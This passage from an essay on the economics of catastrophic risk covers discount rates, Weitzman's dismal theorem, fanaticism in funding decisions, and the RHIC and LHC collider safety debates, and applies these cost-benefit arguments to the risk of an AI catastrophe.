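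Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's very low rate but thought economists were much less sure of the right one than they usually admitted. This uncertainty is a reason to give the distant future more weight than the midpoint of the plausible rates would. Suppose Stern's 1.4% and Nordhaus's 5.5% are equally likely to be correct. The average present value of the $1 trillion in 100 years is then about $127 billion, almost all of it from the 1.4% case, because damage that distant is worth very little at 5.5%. A single rate of 2.1% would give the same value, well below the midpoint of 3.45%. Over ten years the equivalent rate is 3.2%.

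### Agreement on 2%

The two camps are closer than they were in 2007. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on discounting. They recommended rates from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%, which more than three-quarters of them found acceptable. Most did not follow the simple Ramsey rule, so averaging their views on δ, η and g would not reproduce their recommended rates.

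More than 90% accepted some discount rate between 1% and 3%, but that range still leaves room for large disagreement. Damage of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth $370 billion today at 1% and $52 billion at 3%, a sevenfold difference.

Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put similar questions to philosophers, who also strongly supported 2%. In an updated version of DICE, both groups' views supported climate policies in line with the UN's targets. The sample was small, with 29 philosophers according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, and the two groups disagreed about how ethics should enter the calculation. Their agreement on 2% is useful to a finance ministry that needs a discount rate for a flood barrier, but much less useful for extinction, where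 people who reached 2% for different reasons could easily disagree.

### Official rates and the price of carbon

The United States adopted a 2% discount rate in November 2023. Since 2003, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had told agencies to report results at both 3% and 7%. OMB (2023) set the new rate by taking the average return on government bonds over 30 years, 1.7% after inflation, and adding 0.3% to switch to a different measure of inflation. OMB used Nordhaus's descriptive method but got a rate closer to Stern's because it used the return on safe bonds instead of the return on capital.

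The journal article *Circular A-4* (2025) explains that the new guidance also dropped the 7% rate. If a policy displaced private investment, agencies were to add that loss to the policy's estimated cost instead of shrinking all future benefits. For long-lived policies, the discount rate declined over time, from 2.0% for effects up to 2079 to an eventual 1.1%, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

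President Trump instructed OMB to revoke the guidance and bring back the 2003 version, in an executive order quoted in EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, and OMB did so in February 2025. In April, Vought's (2025) *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* also replaced the 2023 guidance for federal programmes with the 1992 version. Neither the climate nor economists' views on discounting had changed in those months. At a 2% discount rate, $1 trillion of damage in 100 years is worth $138 billion today, compared with $1.2 billion at 7%.

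Estimates of the social cost of carbon also rise as the discount rate falls. In 2023 the EPA put the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $120 with a rate of 2.5%, $190 with 2% and $340 with 1.5%. In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) updated the DICE model and reported a major increase in the social cost of carbon and a significantly lower optimal temperature. Their preferred estimate for 2020 was still only about $50 a ton. When they fixed the discount rate at 2%, DICE gave about $176, close to the EPA's $190, and at 5% it gave about $32. Much of the apparent disagreement about climate damage is therefore still about discounting.

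The damage estimates also have problems. In April 2024, three researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a paper in *Nature* projecting that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049. Retraction Watch's *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025) reported that they retracted it in December 2025 after critics found faults in the data and methods. Much of the trouble came from economic data for Uzbekistan. Removing that data lowered the projected loss for 2100 from 62% of world output to 23%.

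The researchers told Retraction Watch that they broadly agreed with the criticisms. Bloomberg Law's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) reports that their corrected results showed a smaller impact. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says they will submit a new version for review. By then, a network of central banks had built the original paper into its climate scenarios, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*. An error of this size got through even though climate economists can check one another's work against decades of temperature and income records. An equally bad error in an estimate of AI risk would be much harder to find.

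Even so, the Uzbek data changed the projected loss by a factor of less than three, compared with a factor of 53 for the choice between Stern's rate and Nordhaus's. Leaving out benefits can matter more than either. When the EPA ended greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026, officials said this would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026), in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*, found that the figure included none of the standards' benefits, and that one of the agency's own calculations showed that the repeal would cost billions. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the net cost at more than $700 billion over about 25 years.

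### Ten years, a hundred and a thousand

People who worry about AI catastrophe often expect it within a decade or two. Over ten years, a benefit is worth only about 1.5 times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's. Take the invented $1 billion safety programme that lowers the chance of everyone's death by 1 in 10,000, and suppose the catastrophe would come in ten years. The programme's benefit-cost ratio of 8,000 becomes about 7,000 at Stern's rate and 4,700 at Nordhaus's. If the programme lowers the chance by only 1 in 100 million, its ratio of 0.8 becomes 0.7 or 0.5. At either rate, the programme passes easily in the first case and fails in the second, so the result depends on the probability.

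This assumes ordinary economic growth. If AI made incomes grow by 10% a year, Nordhaus's δ and η would give a discount rate of 21.5%, and $1 trillion of lost output ten years from now would be worth $143 billion today. Discounting would reduce the value of future lives less than the value of future output, because people pay more to avoid a risk of death as they get richer. If the value of a statistical life grows as fast as income, that growth cancels all of ηg when η is 1 and half of it when η is 2.

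The dispute matters as much for people who have not been born as it did for climate, although someone with a person-affecting view can ignore it here. Extinction would deprive these people of wellbeing itself, so the correction for richer people valuing a dollar less doesn't apply, and the weight given to their wellbeing depends mostly on δ. If humanity would otherwise continue at its present size and level of wellbeing, the whole future is worth about 1,000 years of the present at Stern's δ of 0.1%, and about 67 years at Nordhaus's 1.5%. Wellbeing a thousand years from now keeps 37% of its weight at Stern's δ and less than a millionth at Nordhaus's.

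Stern chose 0.1% for δ as an estimate of the yearly risk of extinction. A climate economist can reasonably treat that risk as fixed, but an analyst of AI safety can't, because the spending is meant to lower it. The value of surviving AI also depends on other extinction risks. If humanity faces a 0.1% risk of extinction each year after surviving AI, it can expect to last about another 1,000 years. If the risk is 1%, it can expect about 100, and surviving AI is worth roughly a tenth as much.

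## Weitzman's theorem on fat-tailed climate risk

Stern and Nordhaus argued mostly about how much distant damage should count today. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, thought the worst possible damage could matter more than the discount rate. He proved what he called the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Under the theorem's assumptions, the expected loss from warming is infinite at any discount rate, and people should give up almost everything they have to make the risk slightly smaller. He didn't recommend doing that. He concluded that a cost-benefit analysis of a possible catastrophe can depend almost entirely on how the analyst treats outcomes that nobody has observed.

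### Why the tail is fat

Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2007 the UN climate panel gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, and could not exclude much higher values. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) fits two curves to figures like these, a thin-tailed normal distribution (the bell curve) and a fat-tailed Pareto distribution. Both give a 50% chance that sensitivity exceeds 3°C and a 15% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. But the chance that it exceeds 10°C is about 1 in 1.4 million under the normal distribution and about 1 in 70 under the Pareto distribution. There are no measurements of warming that large to help choose between the two curves.

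Weitzman expected the fat tail because scientists have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average. If they are certain that the average warming is 3°C and the standard deviation is 1.5°C, the chance of exceeding 10°C on a normal curve is about 1 in 650,000. If they admit a 5% chance that the standard deviation is 5°C, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 250, which is 2,600 times as high, while the middle of the distribution barely changes.

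His model has two dates, today and about two centuries from now. Consumption per person is 1 today and C in the future, after climate damage. He works with the logarithm, Y = ln C, so a very negative Y means ruin. If people know the standard deviation of Y, it can follow a normal distribution. If they have to estimate it from n observations, Y follows a Student-t distribution, which statisticians use when they know neither the true spread nor have enough data to pin it down:

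f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)² / (nν)]^(−(n + k)/2)

In this formula, μ is the average, ν is the sample variance, and k represents what people knew before they saw the data. The curve is roughly bell-shaped in the middle, but far from there it shrinks only as a power of the distance, |y|^−(n + k), whereas a normal curve shrinks faster than any exponential.

### When the expected loss has no limit

A fat tail makes the expected loss infinite only if the loss also grows fast enough to offset the falling probability. For example, suppose utility is −1/C, where C is consumption, which corresponds to η = 2 in the Ramsey rule. If consumption today is 1, utility is −1. Utility drops to −10 if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and to −100 if it falls to a hundredth.

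| Consumption falls to | Utility | Slowly falling probability | Adds to expected loss | Quickly falling probability | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | −10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 1/100 | −100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001 |
| 1/1,000 | −1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 | 1 in 100 million | 0.00001 |

With the slowly falling probabilities, the chance that consumption falls to 10^−j of today's level is proportional to 10^−j. The loss is 10^j, so every step adds the same amount and the sum grows without limit. With the quickly falling probabilities, proportional to 10^−2j, each step adds a tenth as much as the one before and the total is only about 0.0011.

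Weitzman's Student-t distribution has a fatter tail than either. If n + k is 10, then as consumption falls from a ten-billionth of today's level to a ten-billionth of that, the probability density falls only about a thousandfold, while utility, −1/C, becomes ten billion times worse.

He stated the theorem in terms of marginal utility, the value of one extra unit of consumption. The amount that people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future is

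E[M] = β E[e^(−ηY)]

where β is the weight that pure time preference leaves on the future. The average E[e^(−ηY)] is called the moment generating function of Y. For a normal distribution with standard deviation s, it equals e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. The Student-t has no finite moment generating function, because e^(−ηy) grows exponentially as y becomes more negative and the probability shrinks only as a power. E[M] is therefore infinite for any positive η and β. If η is above 1, expected utility is minus infinity for the same reason.

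More data never removes the infinity, but it does make the problem start at a lower level of consumption. With η at 2 and n + k at 10, the exponential starts to outgrow the shrinking probability when consumption is below about 0.7% of today's. With n + k at 100, that happens at about 10^−22 of today's consumption. Everyone would have starved long before consumption fell that far, since an income of $15,000 would have shrunk to far less than a trillionth of a cent.

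### Objections to the infinity

The theorem requires severe damage as well as high temperatures. In Nordhaus's DICE model, warming of 10°C reduces output by 19%. Weitzman pointed out that if incomes grow by 2% a year for two centuries, people would then be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. He found that implausibly mild, and cited research by Sherwood and Huber on the heat the human body can survive. With 11 or 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours outdoors could kill them. Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus had not designed his damage formula for such temperatures.

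Nordhaus thought the theorem's other assumptions were too strong. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagined an asteroid that might hit the Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. If zero consumption has a utility of minus infinity, the world should pay even when the chance of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. But real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

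He also looked for a fat tail in falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Large falls were common, but their probability declined fast enough with size that η would have to be at least 4 for expected marginal utility to be infinite, whereas Weitzman used 2. This evidence is useful for wars and depressions but weaker for global catastrophes, since a ruined country can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and that no universal rule determines when to use cost-benefit analysis.

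In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, the MIT economist Pindyck (2010) objected to infinite marginal utility itself. Extra food is worth a great deal to a starving person, but its value is finite. He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C, and assumed that T degrees of warming cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T). With η at 2 and no cap on marginal utility, expected marginal utility is 13 times today's under the thin-tailed distribution and infinite under the fat-tailed one.

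If marginal utility instead stops rising at 6°C, when people have lost 86% of their consumption, Pindyck's formulas give about 11 for the thin tail and 9 for the fat one. The thin tail then makes the stronger case for cutting emissions because it puts more probability on warming of 2 or 3°C, which is already very harmful in his model. If the cap is at 15°C, the figures are about 13 and 17, and the fat tail again makes the stronger case. Either way, a large enough chance of disaster can justify strong policy without a fat tail.

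### Putting a price on civilisation

Weitzman had already bounded the loss in 2009 by assuming a floor on consumption, below which people die. He derived the floor from the value of a statistical life. If λ (lambda) is that value divided by a year's consumption, and η is 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. Ordinary estimates put λ at about 100, which makes the floor about 1%. He thought λ should be much higher when it represents the value of civilisation or life on Earth. In his formal statement of the theorem, E[M] grows without limit as λ does, however much data people have.

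In his example, if λ is 1,000 and the chance of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5%, people would give up 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. If λ is 100, they would give up 33%. The answer is no longer infinite, but it still depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows how to estimate.

Weitzman therefore called infinity "a side show" in his reply to the critics. A cap on utility or temperature makes the result finite, but the analyst must still choose the cap. He added that a policymaker who gives equal credence to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe does more harm than wrongly preparing for one. Homeowners buy fire insurance for the same reason, even if one of two equally credible advisers says their house won't burn.

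This reasoning is convincing when each model has a 50% chance of being right. But it could still favor the frightening model if that model had a one-in-a-billion chance of being right and predicted a large enough loss.

### Later evidence on climate sensitivity

In 2009 Weitzman estimated about a 5% chance that eventual warming would exceed 10°C and about a 1% chance that it would exceed 20°C, though he called these figures "unbelievably crude". He had averaged the upper ends of 22 studies and added warming from gases released by thawing soils. Nordhaus objected that the studies drew on partly independent evidence, so combining them properly would give a narrower range than averaging their extremes.

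The UN climate panel's 2021 assessment narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C and gave 2–5°C as the very likely range. These ranges make Weitzman's numbers look too high, but they don't establish the shape of the tail beyond 5°C, where some feedbacks take centuries to appear. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, reviewed the field and knew of no study that had tested whether the estimated probabilities follow a power law or fall exponentially. Economists know even less about how an economy would cope with 7°C of warming. Anthoff and Tol (2022), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, looked for the fat tail in estimates of the social cost of carbon instead, and found that two of three widely used models did not support the theorem.

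The exact bound sometimes matters less than Weitzman feared. Conte and Kelly cite a model by Newbold and Daigneault in which a consumption floor of 0.5% justifies spending 10% of consumption a year to prevent all warming, while a floor of one ten-millionth justifies spending 99%. But in a 2017 version of DICE, eliminating carbon emissions cost only 7.4% of world output, so it would be worth doing under either floor. If a government knows the cost of the strongest available policy, it only needs to know whether avoiding the risk is worth more than that.

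They also describe models in which governments learn how sensitive the climate is and adjust their policies in time. Warming takes decades, so governments could plausibly do this for much of the risk. People who lost control of an advanced AI system might have no chance to learn and adjust.

### How much of the theorem applies to AI

Weitzman named "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible catastrophes. He thought climate change was more worrying than any of them, but he admitted that this might be little more than intuition, and he gave reasons only for ranking it above asteroids and genetically modified crops. Astronomers have a long record of asteroid impacts, and natural selection has already tested countless genetic changes. Nothing similar limits how badly advanced AI could go wrong, so by his reasoning AI seems closer to climate change than to asteroids.

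The infinity does not carry over to deaths, however. Consumption in a model can keep falling tenfold without limit, but deaths cannot exceed the population. If a disaster ten times as deadly is only ten times as rare, each tenfold step adds the same amount to expected deaths, but there are only about seven steps from a thousand deaths to eight billion. If we count only people alive now and value each life at $10 million, the loss cannot exceed $80 quadrillion.

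Extinction either happens or it doesn't, so an analyst who is unsure of its probability should use a weighted average of the estimates. Giving equal weight to a 1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance yields about 0.5%. Almost all of that comes from the higher estimate, so Weitzman's advice to lean towards the worse model still partly applies. With η at 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of extinction is qλ/(1 + qλ).

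| Probability of extinction removed | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 83% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 50% |

In the first column, which is close to how people value their own lives, the result depends almost entirely on the probability. In the last, it is worth giving up half of everything people consume to avoid even a one-in-a-million risk. Jones's model of AI risk also has a bounded loss, and he has to choose values for the same two quantities.

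Counting future people can remove the bound. Suppose the future might contain a trillion people, and a future ten times as large is always half as likely. Each step then adds five times as many expected lives as the one before, so the total has no limit. A small pure time preference may not restore the bound. If the population grows by 0.2% a year and δ is 0.1%, the discounted total still grows forever. Physics presumably limits how many people can ever live, but an analyst who uses that limit has to guess it, and the benefit rises in proportion to the guess.

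The economist Antony Millner found that a society can count a catastrophe as infinitely bad even when each person's utility is bounded. He argued that the usual formulas for adding up welfare are poorly suited to catastrophes that change population size, and proposed an alternative that gives them less weight.

An infinite loss would also be useless for ranking programmes. Any two that lowered the chance of extinction would have infinite benefits, even if one lowered it a thousand times as much as the other. Nordhaus noticed a related gap, which is that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, they are no reason to spend more, however terrible they are. Similarly, the size of an AI catastrophe is no reason to pay for research that wouldn't make it less likely.

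### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Even a finite bound can be high enough for tiny probabilities to determine a ranking. Suppose a funder could spend $1 billion on mosquito nets and save 200,000 lives. A second applicant claims that the same money would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 10^15, and that the future could hold 10^24 people. That is a billion expected lives, 5,000 times as many as the nets would save. A third applicant claims a reduction of 1 in 10^20 and a future of 10^30 people, which comes to ten billion expected lives. The funder can't check either applicant's numbers, or even tell whether the projects would lower the risk rather than raise it. If the funder ranks projects by expected lives saved, the applicant who imagines the largest future comes first.

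Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. In a well-known version, Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return, and he can always raise the promise to offset your distrust.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but many small risks can add up to a large one. A government that ignored every risk below one in a million could be unprepared for a thousand separate dangers just under that limit, with a combined chance of nearly 1 in 1,000. Capping the value of the future avoids this problem, but it implies that once enough people exist, another trillion good lives add almost no value.

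Funders may do better to distrust claims more as they get larger. If a claim of ten times the benefit is less than a tenth as likely to be true, larger claims add less and less, as in the quickly falling column of the −1/C example. This seems sensible when the only evidence is the applicant's word. But nobody has a good rule for how fast the distrust should grow, and a funder whose distrust grows too fast would dismiss some real catastrophes in advance.

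Small reductions in risk can still be worthwhile. Wearing a seat belt on a single drive lowers your chance of dying by less than one in a million, but it is worth doing because the drives add up and researchers have measured the effect. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%, a programme that lowers it by 1 in 10,000 could be one of 500 that together remove the danger. For much smaller reductions, the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend on whether future people count. The weaker version of the invented $1 billion programme, which failed with a ratio of 0.8, would pass with a ratio of 800 if the funder counted a thousand times as many people as are alive today.

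## Weighing particle accelerators against a tiny chance of destroying the Earth

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some members of the public worried that the collisions might destroy the Earth, so the laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, later faced the same question about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Like the funder's applicants in the previous section, these cases involved weighing a tiny probability against an enormous loss. But here physicists had evidence that put an upper limit on the probability, and the dispute was about whether that limit was low enough.

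### The evidence from cosmic rays

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three disasters that a particle collision might cause. It might form a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or it might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei and convert them until the whole Earth became a ball about 100 metres in radius.

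The four physicists thought theory ruled out all three, but they also looked for natural versions of the experiment. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei, and they have been colliding with each other and with other matter for billions of years. Roughly 10^47 comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11 in ten years. Since the natural collisions did not destroy space, the chance that RHIC would do so is at most about 2 in 10^36.

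Strangelets were harder to exclude. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed that the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic rays doesn't rule out a danger from RHIC. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving so fast that it would probably break up, whereas RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave one almost at rest. Dar and colleagues therefore estimated how often cosmic rays collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars, and the stars would then explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits the risk from RHIC to about 2 in a billion a year.

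This argument also had a gap, because a strangelet that lived for only a fraction of a second would decay before it reached a star but might still do damage on Earth. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) examined such flaws and noted that they did not affect the theoretical arguments.

At the LHC, people worried mostly about black holes. In 1999 physicists had said that no foreseeable collider could make one, but two years later theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. A CERN panel then relied on Hawking radiation, which should make tiny black holes evaporate. Nobody had observed this process, and in 2004 a respected theorist questioned it. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, still expected evaporation but added evidence from astronomy. They estimated that cosmic rays hitting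 the Earth have already produced as many comparable collisions as about 100,000 complete LHC programmes would. Black holes made this way might fly straight through the planet, so they also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such black holes. Those stars have lasted much longer than they could have with a dangerous black hole growing inside.

In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) found this history worrying because physicists kept replacing one confident assurance with another. But we would also expect them to do this if they were taking objections seriously, and the 2008 argument was stronger than the one from 1999.

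### How small is small enough?

Dar and his colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But a risk of 2 in a billion a year, repeated for 500 million years, adds up to one expected disaster. Kent (2003) pointed out this mistake, and a similar one by Jaffe and his colleagues in the Brookhaven group, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. The first version of the Brookhaven paper had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 over ten years as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the group withdrew the remark, lowered the limit to about 1 in 100,000, and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

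Kent multiplied the upper limits on the risk by the world's six billion people. The CERN group's ten-year limit of 2 in 100 million gives at most 120 expected deaths, and the Brookhaven group's most cautious limit gives at most 60,000. The true risk may well be zero. Alvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN physicists, called the multiplication "absurd". Kent replied that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk-averse society should dislike a gamble with the same expected deaths at least as much.

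Kent derived an acceptable limit from British rules on radioactive waste, which require operators to keep reducing the risk of an accident until it is below 1 in a million a year. Such an accident might kill about five people. Killing six billion would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent policy would require a risk below 1 in 10^15 a year. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years at about its present size, counting future lives lowers the limit to 1 in 10^22.

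One could object that such a standard would stop science, since hardly anyone could prove a new experiment that safe. Kent thought it was too early to abandon the standard. Physicists could have tightened the limits for RHIC with more theoretical work and cautious trial runs, and society might have to accept losing some experiments. If the standard proved impossible to apply consistently, governments could revise it.

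This is a reasonable answer for a collider that can wait a few years, but it doesn't show that 1 in 10^15 is the right limit. Kent conceded that basic research might lead to discoveries that save many lives, and the chance of this could easily be greater than 1 in 10^15. A limit that ignores benefits would forbid some experiments that save more lives than they risk.

Some people at the laboratories proposed accepting any risk smaller than the risk of extinction by an asteroid, which Kent put at around 1 in a billion a year. Kent was unconvinced, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that everybody dies eventually.

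### Posner's calculation and Johnson's reply

Richard Posner, an American appeals court judge known for applying economics to law, did include the benefits when he assessed whether RHIC was worth running in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). According to Johnson, a law professor, Posner valued each life at $50,000 and doubled the total as a rough allowance for future people, which put the loss from extinction at $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting. He put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million a year, or 1 in a million over ten years. He admitted that his figure for the benefits, $250 million a year, was arbitrary.

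The last column below uses Johnson's alternative value of $5 million per life. For six billion people, that comes to $30 quadrillion, not counting future generations. Discounting this by the same proportion as Posner's total leaves $25 quadrillion.

| Over ten years | Posner: $50,000 per life | With $5 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of research | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Construction and running costs | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
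| Loss if everyone dies | $500 trillion | $25 quadrillion |
| Expected loss at 1 in a million | $0.5 billion | $25 billion |
| Net result | −$0.1 billion | −$24.6 billion |

Posner's result is sensitive to his assumptions. RHIC would have passed his cost-benefit test if he had valued a life at less than $40,000. Johnson tried $35,000 per life and research benefits of $350 million a year, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future people. Including it lowers the gain to about $950 million, so RHIC still passes.

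The much larger disagreement is about whether to value lives less when the risk is small. Studies of pay in dangerous jobs had suggested a value of about $5 million per life. Posner used a hundredth of that, $50,000, because he thought people demand proportionately less to accept a tiny risk, and perhaps nothing. His figure implies that a person would accept a one-in-a-million chance of death for 5 cents, rather than the $5 implied by the studies.

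Johnson objected that a death is just as bad when it was unlikely beforehand. Posner may be right about how people behave, but his adjustment leads to inconsistent decisions. Suppose physicists propose a thousand experiments, each with a one-in-a-million risk. At 5 cents per experiment, a person would accept the whole series for $50. But together the experiments carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000, and the same person would want about $5,000 to accept that risk if the usual value applied. A government that judged the experiments one at a time could approve a series that it would reject as a whole.

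A better reason for valuing a life at less than $5 million is that the figure comes from workers in rich countries, and most people are poorer. But even at $500,000, the expected loss would be $2.5 billion, more than all the benefits.

Johnson also showed that the total can vary enormously. Counting five billion more years of human life at $129,000 per person per year makes extinction a loss of nearly $4 septillion (a 4 followed by 24 zeros). Under the traditional American law of negligence, which awards no damages for death itself, the loss might be zero. He concluded that cost-benefit analysis offers little insight into the case.

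That seems too pessimistic. At $5 million per life and with Posner's other figures, RHIC passes the cost-benefit test if the risk over ten years is below about 1 in 60 million. The CERN group's limit of 2 in 100 million, or 1 in 50 million, is slightly too high. A risk of 1 in a billion would pass easily, with an expected loss of $25 million. Physicists can therefore use the calculation to work out how strong their evidence has to be, provided that the estimated benefits are roughly right and that future generations don't dominate the total.

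### When the safety argument may be wrong

Suppose, then, that a safety report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that we should not simply adopt this number, because it assumes that the report contains no serious mistake. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability we need is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

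The report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument, a thousand times the report's figure. In the RHIC calculation, this raises the expected loss from $25 million to $25 billion, so the experiment fails the cost-benefit test.

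A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially high. Ord and his colleagues counted about 30 steps in the CERN group's strangelet argument. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Serious review can also miss mistakes. Johnson (2017) recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a 2007 test because of a simple design mistake that four engineering reviews had missed.

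In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out a subtler problem with the cosmic-ray argument. However common such disasters were, we could only find ourselves on a planet that had survived. They used the dates at which planets form to calculate a limit on the disaster rate that avoids this bias. A reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, identified a "fundamental error" in this correction. If disasters strike at a constant rate, as Tegmark and Bostrom had assumed, a planet's formation date gives no information about that rate.

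If an estimate of 1 in a billion is wrong, it can overstate the risk by at most 1 in a billion, but it can understate it by far more. Independent arguments can reduce this problem, because they would all have to fail together. Ord and his colleagues praised CERN's black hole analysis for combining several.

The weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and his colleagues admitted that nobody knows this chance, but thought it would be too bold to put it below 0.15% for the LHC without a further argument. Jaffe and his colleagues had already noted that a flaw in the cosmic-ray evidence would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely to exist, which is a reason to go lower. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the LHC causes 650 expected deaths. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is instead 1 in a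 million, it causes fewer than one. The formula gives good reason to distrust a figure of 1 in a billion, but it does not provide a replacement.

### Assessors with a stake

The physicists who knew enough to judge the risk usually wanted the experiment to go ahead. CERN employed four of the five people who wrote the 2008 LHC review. Johnson found that every major paper defending the safety of either collider had an author with ties to the experiments, and compared this to a drug company bringing a medicine to market on the word of its own employees. John Ellis, who co-wrote the 2008 review, later called the result of such reviews a "foregone conclusion".

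Someone who has spent a career building a collider may accept a somewhat higher risk than other people would, without wanting anyone to die. So it isn't enough to reply, as defenders sometimes do, that physicists love their children and would not gamble with their lives. A physicist with private doubts also has little reason to speak up, because they would look foolish if the machine ran safely, and nobody would ever know whether it was dangerous if they stopped it.

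A personal stake doesn't make an argument wrong, and outside astronomers can check evidence such as the age of a white dwarf. Kent proposed that society agree on limits on acceptable risk before anyone proposes an experiment, and that people with nothing to gain take part in the assessment. Ord and his colleagues suggested setting a team that tries to demonstrate the danger against a team that tries to assess it objectively.

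### From colliders to AI

An AI catastrophe would also be a single irreversible event with no precedent, and many of the people who understand the newest systems have a stake in the assessment because they work for the companies that build them. But Ord and his colleagues warned that a protester's wish to find danger may bias a model as much as an advocate's wish to find safety.

Their formula pulls extreme estimates of AI risk towards the middle. Suppose someone argues that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a million, and we think there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then about 0.5%. If the argument were instead that catastrophe is 99% likely, the overall risk would be about 90%. The correction matters much less for someone whose estimate is already 5%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people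 give for AI disaster are "very far from tiny", and defends using contested expert judgement when a decision can't wait for anything better.

Stars have survived natural cosmic-ray collisions more energetic than the LHC's, which makes it possible to derive a limit on the risk like 2 in 100 million. We have no comparable natural record for advanced AI, so nobody can derive such a limit for it. Experience with existing AI helps, but it only covers systems weaker than the ones in question.

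AI could also bring far larger benefits than a collider, and delay would forgo some of them. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system would add a total of $10 trillion to the world's income. Using the earlier figure of $80 quadrillion for the loss of everyone alive, the system would pass a cost-benefit test if its risk of killing everyone were below 1 in 8,000. That limit is thousands of times the risk that RHIC's benefits could justify, but still much lower than 5%.

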